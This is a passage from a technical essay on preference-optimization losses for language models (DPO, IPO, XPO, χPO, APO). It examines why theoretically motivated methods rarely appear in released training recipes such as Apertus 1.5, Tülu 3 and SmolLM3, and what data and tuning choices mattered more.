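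The methods that theorists designed for choosing samples have had less influence on practice. In *Apertus 1.5*, a judge scores 8 or 12 responses from the current policy, and the best and worst form a preference pair. The procedure does not use XPO's exploration bonus, an enhancer that seeks informative comparisons, or PILAF's correction for the direction of the update. The Apertus team took its pairing rule from earlier work, where it performed best of several rules compared in an experiment.

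### Losses that stayed in the software

IPO is easy to try. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists it among the DPO losses, and a user can select it by changing one word in the configuration. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* page, the code library of the chip company Cerebras, and the training library EasyDeL also include it. These listings are not all independent, because PyTorch and Cerebras credit TRL's code as the basis for theirs.

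| Method | Origin | Software option | Use in a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Google DeepMind | TRL, PyTorch, Cerebras, EasyDeL | None found |
| DPO-Positive | Abacus.AI | Cerebras | Smaug, by its inventors |
| XPO | Microsoft Research and universities | TRL | None found |
| Nash-MD | Mostly Google DeepMind | TRL | None found |
| χPO | Microsoft Research and universities | None found | None found |
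| AuxDPO | Gopalan and colleagues | None found | None found |

Industry researchers helped develop the most theoretical methods in this table. XPO and χPO came from teams of academic and industry researchers, and IPO and Nash-MD came largely from Google, which trains some of the best-known models. Ties to a large laboratory were evidently not enough to get a method into a public training recipe, though Google may use these methods without saying so.

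TRL has a trainer for XPO, documented on Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* page. It has also offered a setting that replaces reverse KL with other divergences, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Reverse KL*. Developers can use these methods but seldom do. Library options make the methods easier for experimenters to use, but they aren't evidence that anyone trained a deployed model with them.

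Developers did adopt one alternative loss, anchored preference optimization (APO), a DPO variant that controls whether each response gains or loses probability. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with APO, and EasyDeL includes two versions of it. *EngGPT2* (2026) also labels its preference stage APO. Its developers saved 16 checkpoints during post-training and tested weighted averages of them, an approach they took from SmolLM3. APO addresses likelihood displacement, so theorists and practitioners share an interest in that problem, though APO is a different remedy from filtering by CHES score.

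χPO has had more than two years to spread, and it takes only a small change to the code. It has a numerical difficulty, because it uses the probability ratio itself as well as its logarithm. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the ratio overflows once the log-ratio reaches about 89, which is 0.18 per token for a response of 500 tokens, so the code has to cap it. χPO also limits the ratio of a whole response, whereas length normalisation, which developers did adopt, lets that ratio grow with length. For AuxDPO, PEPO and LatentCP-DPO it is too early to judge, since they date from late 2025 and 2026.

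### Where the Bradley-Terry critiques went

The logistic loss remains TRL's default. *Jais 2* and the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues both present DPO as an application of the Bradley-Terry model, which the survey describes as widely used. No public recipe cites cyclic preferences as a reason for choosing a loss.

Meta also tried to use the strength of each preference, which annotators for Llama 3 rated on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For Llama 2, the reward model's loss had included a margin term that encouraged a wider gap in score when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped that term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew. It then used the ratings mainly as a filter, keeping only the pairs in the top two levels. This removes many of the near ties, where training DPO on a single label is most likely to go wrong.

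Language models now judge the responses in most public preference datasets, a bigger change than any in how the labels are used. The judge for the offline data in *Apertus 1.5* rates each response separately from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the highest average wins. Preferences based on a single score can't form a cycle, so the objection that Bradley-Terry can't represent cycles no longer applies to these labels, and there is much less reason to use Nash learning.

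The problems with pooling different people's preferences remain in a different form. Disagreement among users never reaches the dataset, because the judge model has already settled every question. The four ratings also correlate at 0.84 to 0.92, so they measure little more than one overall quality. The judge in *Apertus 1.5* was one of the 24 models that wrote responses, and it supplied 21.6% of the winners. The team says it can't rule out that the judge favoured its own answers.

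These labels don't solve the problem of infinite margins either. About 87% of the preferred responses scored at least 4.9, and about 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2. If the true win rate on such pairs is close to 1, a single label is less misleading than it would be for a near tie. But β still doesn't set a stopping point, and developers rely on a short run. *Apertus 1.5* and the final Tülu 3 recipe use one pass over the data.

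### Why the repairs had so little effect

One explanation is that the theorems depend on constants that nobody can measure. The right exploration bonus in XPO depends on coverability, AuxDPO's guarantee requires a β above an unknown threshold, and no estimator of triangle-curl exists for ordinary datasets. This is an obstacle when the constant determines how much data to collect. The explanation is weaker when a method has a single adjustable number, since developers already choose β by trying several values.

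New losses are also tested on models smaller than those they are meant for. The main test of χPO used a model with one billion parameters. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), typical of the larger academic experiments, trains models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two GPUs, using preference data that follow SimPO's procedure. Results at this size may not hold for larger models. When the Apertus team applied its best online settings from the 8-billion-parameter model to one with 70 billion, the average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens. Small tests can also miss a method's advantage, as with QRPO, whose advantage over DPO appeared only in the larger model.

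The gains claimed for new losses are often no bigger than the effect of tuning. In Ai2's early test, scores for the six settings of length-normalised DPO differed by up to 10.5 points. Later, with a 70-billion-parameter model, increasing the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the score by 1.6 points on one data mix and lowered it by 3.2 on another. The ten best of the 60 ordinary DPO runs for *Apertus 1.5* scored within half a point of each other. Developers therefore have little reason to switch to a new loss that beats an untuned baseline by one point.

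An average score also doesn't show which benchmarks improved. The best ordinary DPO run in that search gained an average of 4.1 points across 16 benchmarks, but half of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 5.1 to 37.7. The same run lost 14 points on ToxiGen, a test of handling toxic language. Weighting these two benchmarks differently could change which loss looks best.

Better data often bring larger and more reliable gains than a change of algorithm. With the same loss, Ai2's final mix of preference data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for its smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. Adding unique prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same 64,000 prompts did not, even when the dataset grew to 383,000 pairs. Ant Group likewise found that repeating prompts doesn't necessarily improve the result. Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far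 less than the data and the starting model. Developers found their gains by choosing better comparisons, and bounds that shrink with the number of independent comparisons are little help in making that choice.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has meanwhile replaced preference optimization for part of training. Ai2 introduced the method in Tülu 3, with about 30,000 problems in mathematics and precise instruction following. *Apertus 1.5* used 349,300 prompts in this stage, which came before DPO. When a program can check an answer, there is no hidden reward to infer, so the Bradley-Terry model and the identifiability of rewards no longer matter for that part of training.

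Preference training still changes responses in ways that the checks cannot. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, it lengthened the average response from 253 to 495 tokens and raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while the instruction-following scores changed by less than a point. Some of the rise may come from the longer responses, because language-model judges tend to score longer responses higher. Lambert expects developers who have built systems for reinforcement learning to use them for preferences as well, which would further reduce DPO's role.

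Developers probably leave IPO unused because it brings no visible gain once they have tuned the learning rate, improved the data and stopped training after one pass. Stopping early already prevents most of the damage that IPO's finite target is meant to prevent. Unmeasurable constants and difficult software can't explain the lack of use, because IPO has been available in common libraries for years, has only one constant to tune and takes no more compute than DPO.

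### Influence through the data

A theorem may guide data collection even if nobody uses the algorithm that came with it. A developer who learns from the coverage results to sample from the current policy would report ordinary DPO on better data, perhaps without a citation, and the test of influence would miss this. The known dates don't support this explanation for online sampling, because developers were collecting comparisons in rounds before the theorems appeared.

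The pairs from a strong and a weak model are a more interesting case, because theory shows what DPO learns from them. If the large model always writes the preferred response and the small one the rejected response, winners and losers come independently from two separate distributions, which Pukdee and colleagues proved is enough for Bradley-Terry to hold. With their formula for the reward, the optimum of ordinary DPO is

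π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( p_large(y|x) / p_small(y|x) )^(1/β).

The policy moves towards text that the large model is more likely to write than the small one. Where the two models behave alike, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and has no influence, so the difference between the models could matter more than the quality of either. The risk is that DPO will reinforce a harmless habit of the large model as strongly as a real improvement if the small model lacks both.

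Pukdee and colleagues published their proof in 2026, but Lambert reports that the developers of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 had already arrived at the same pair of models independently in 2025. Developers could still use the warning in the paper about pairs in which the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one. Some of the human data for Llama 3 had this form, because annotators edited preferred responses to improve them and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Training on equal numbers of edited and independently written pairs, with the same prompts and the same loss, would show whether the warning matters in practice.
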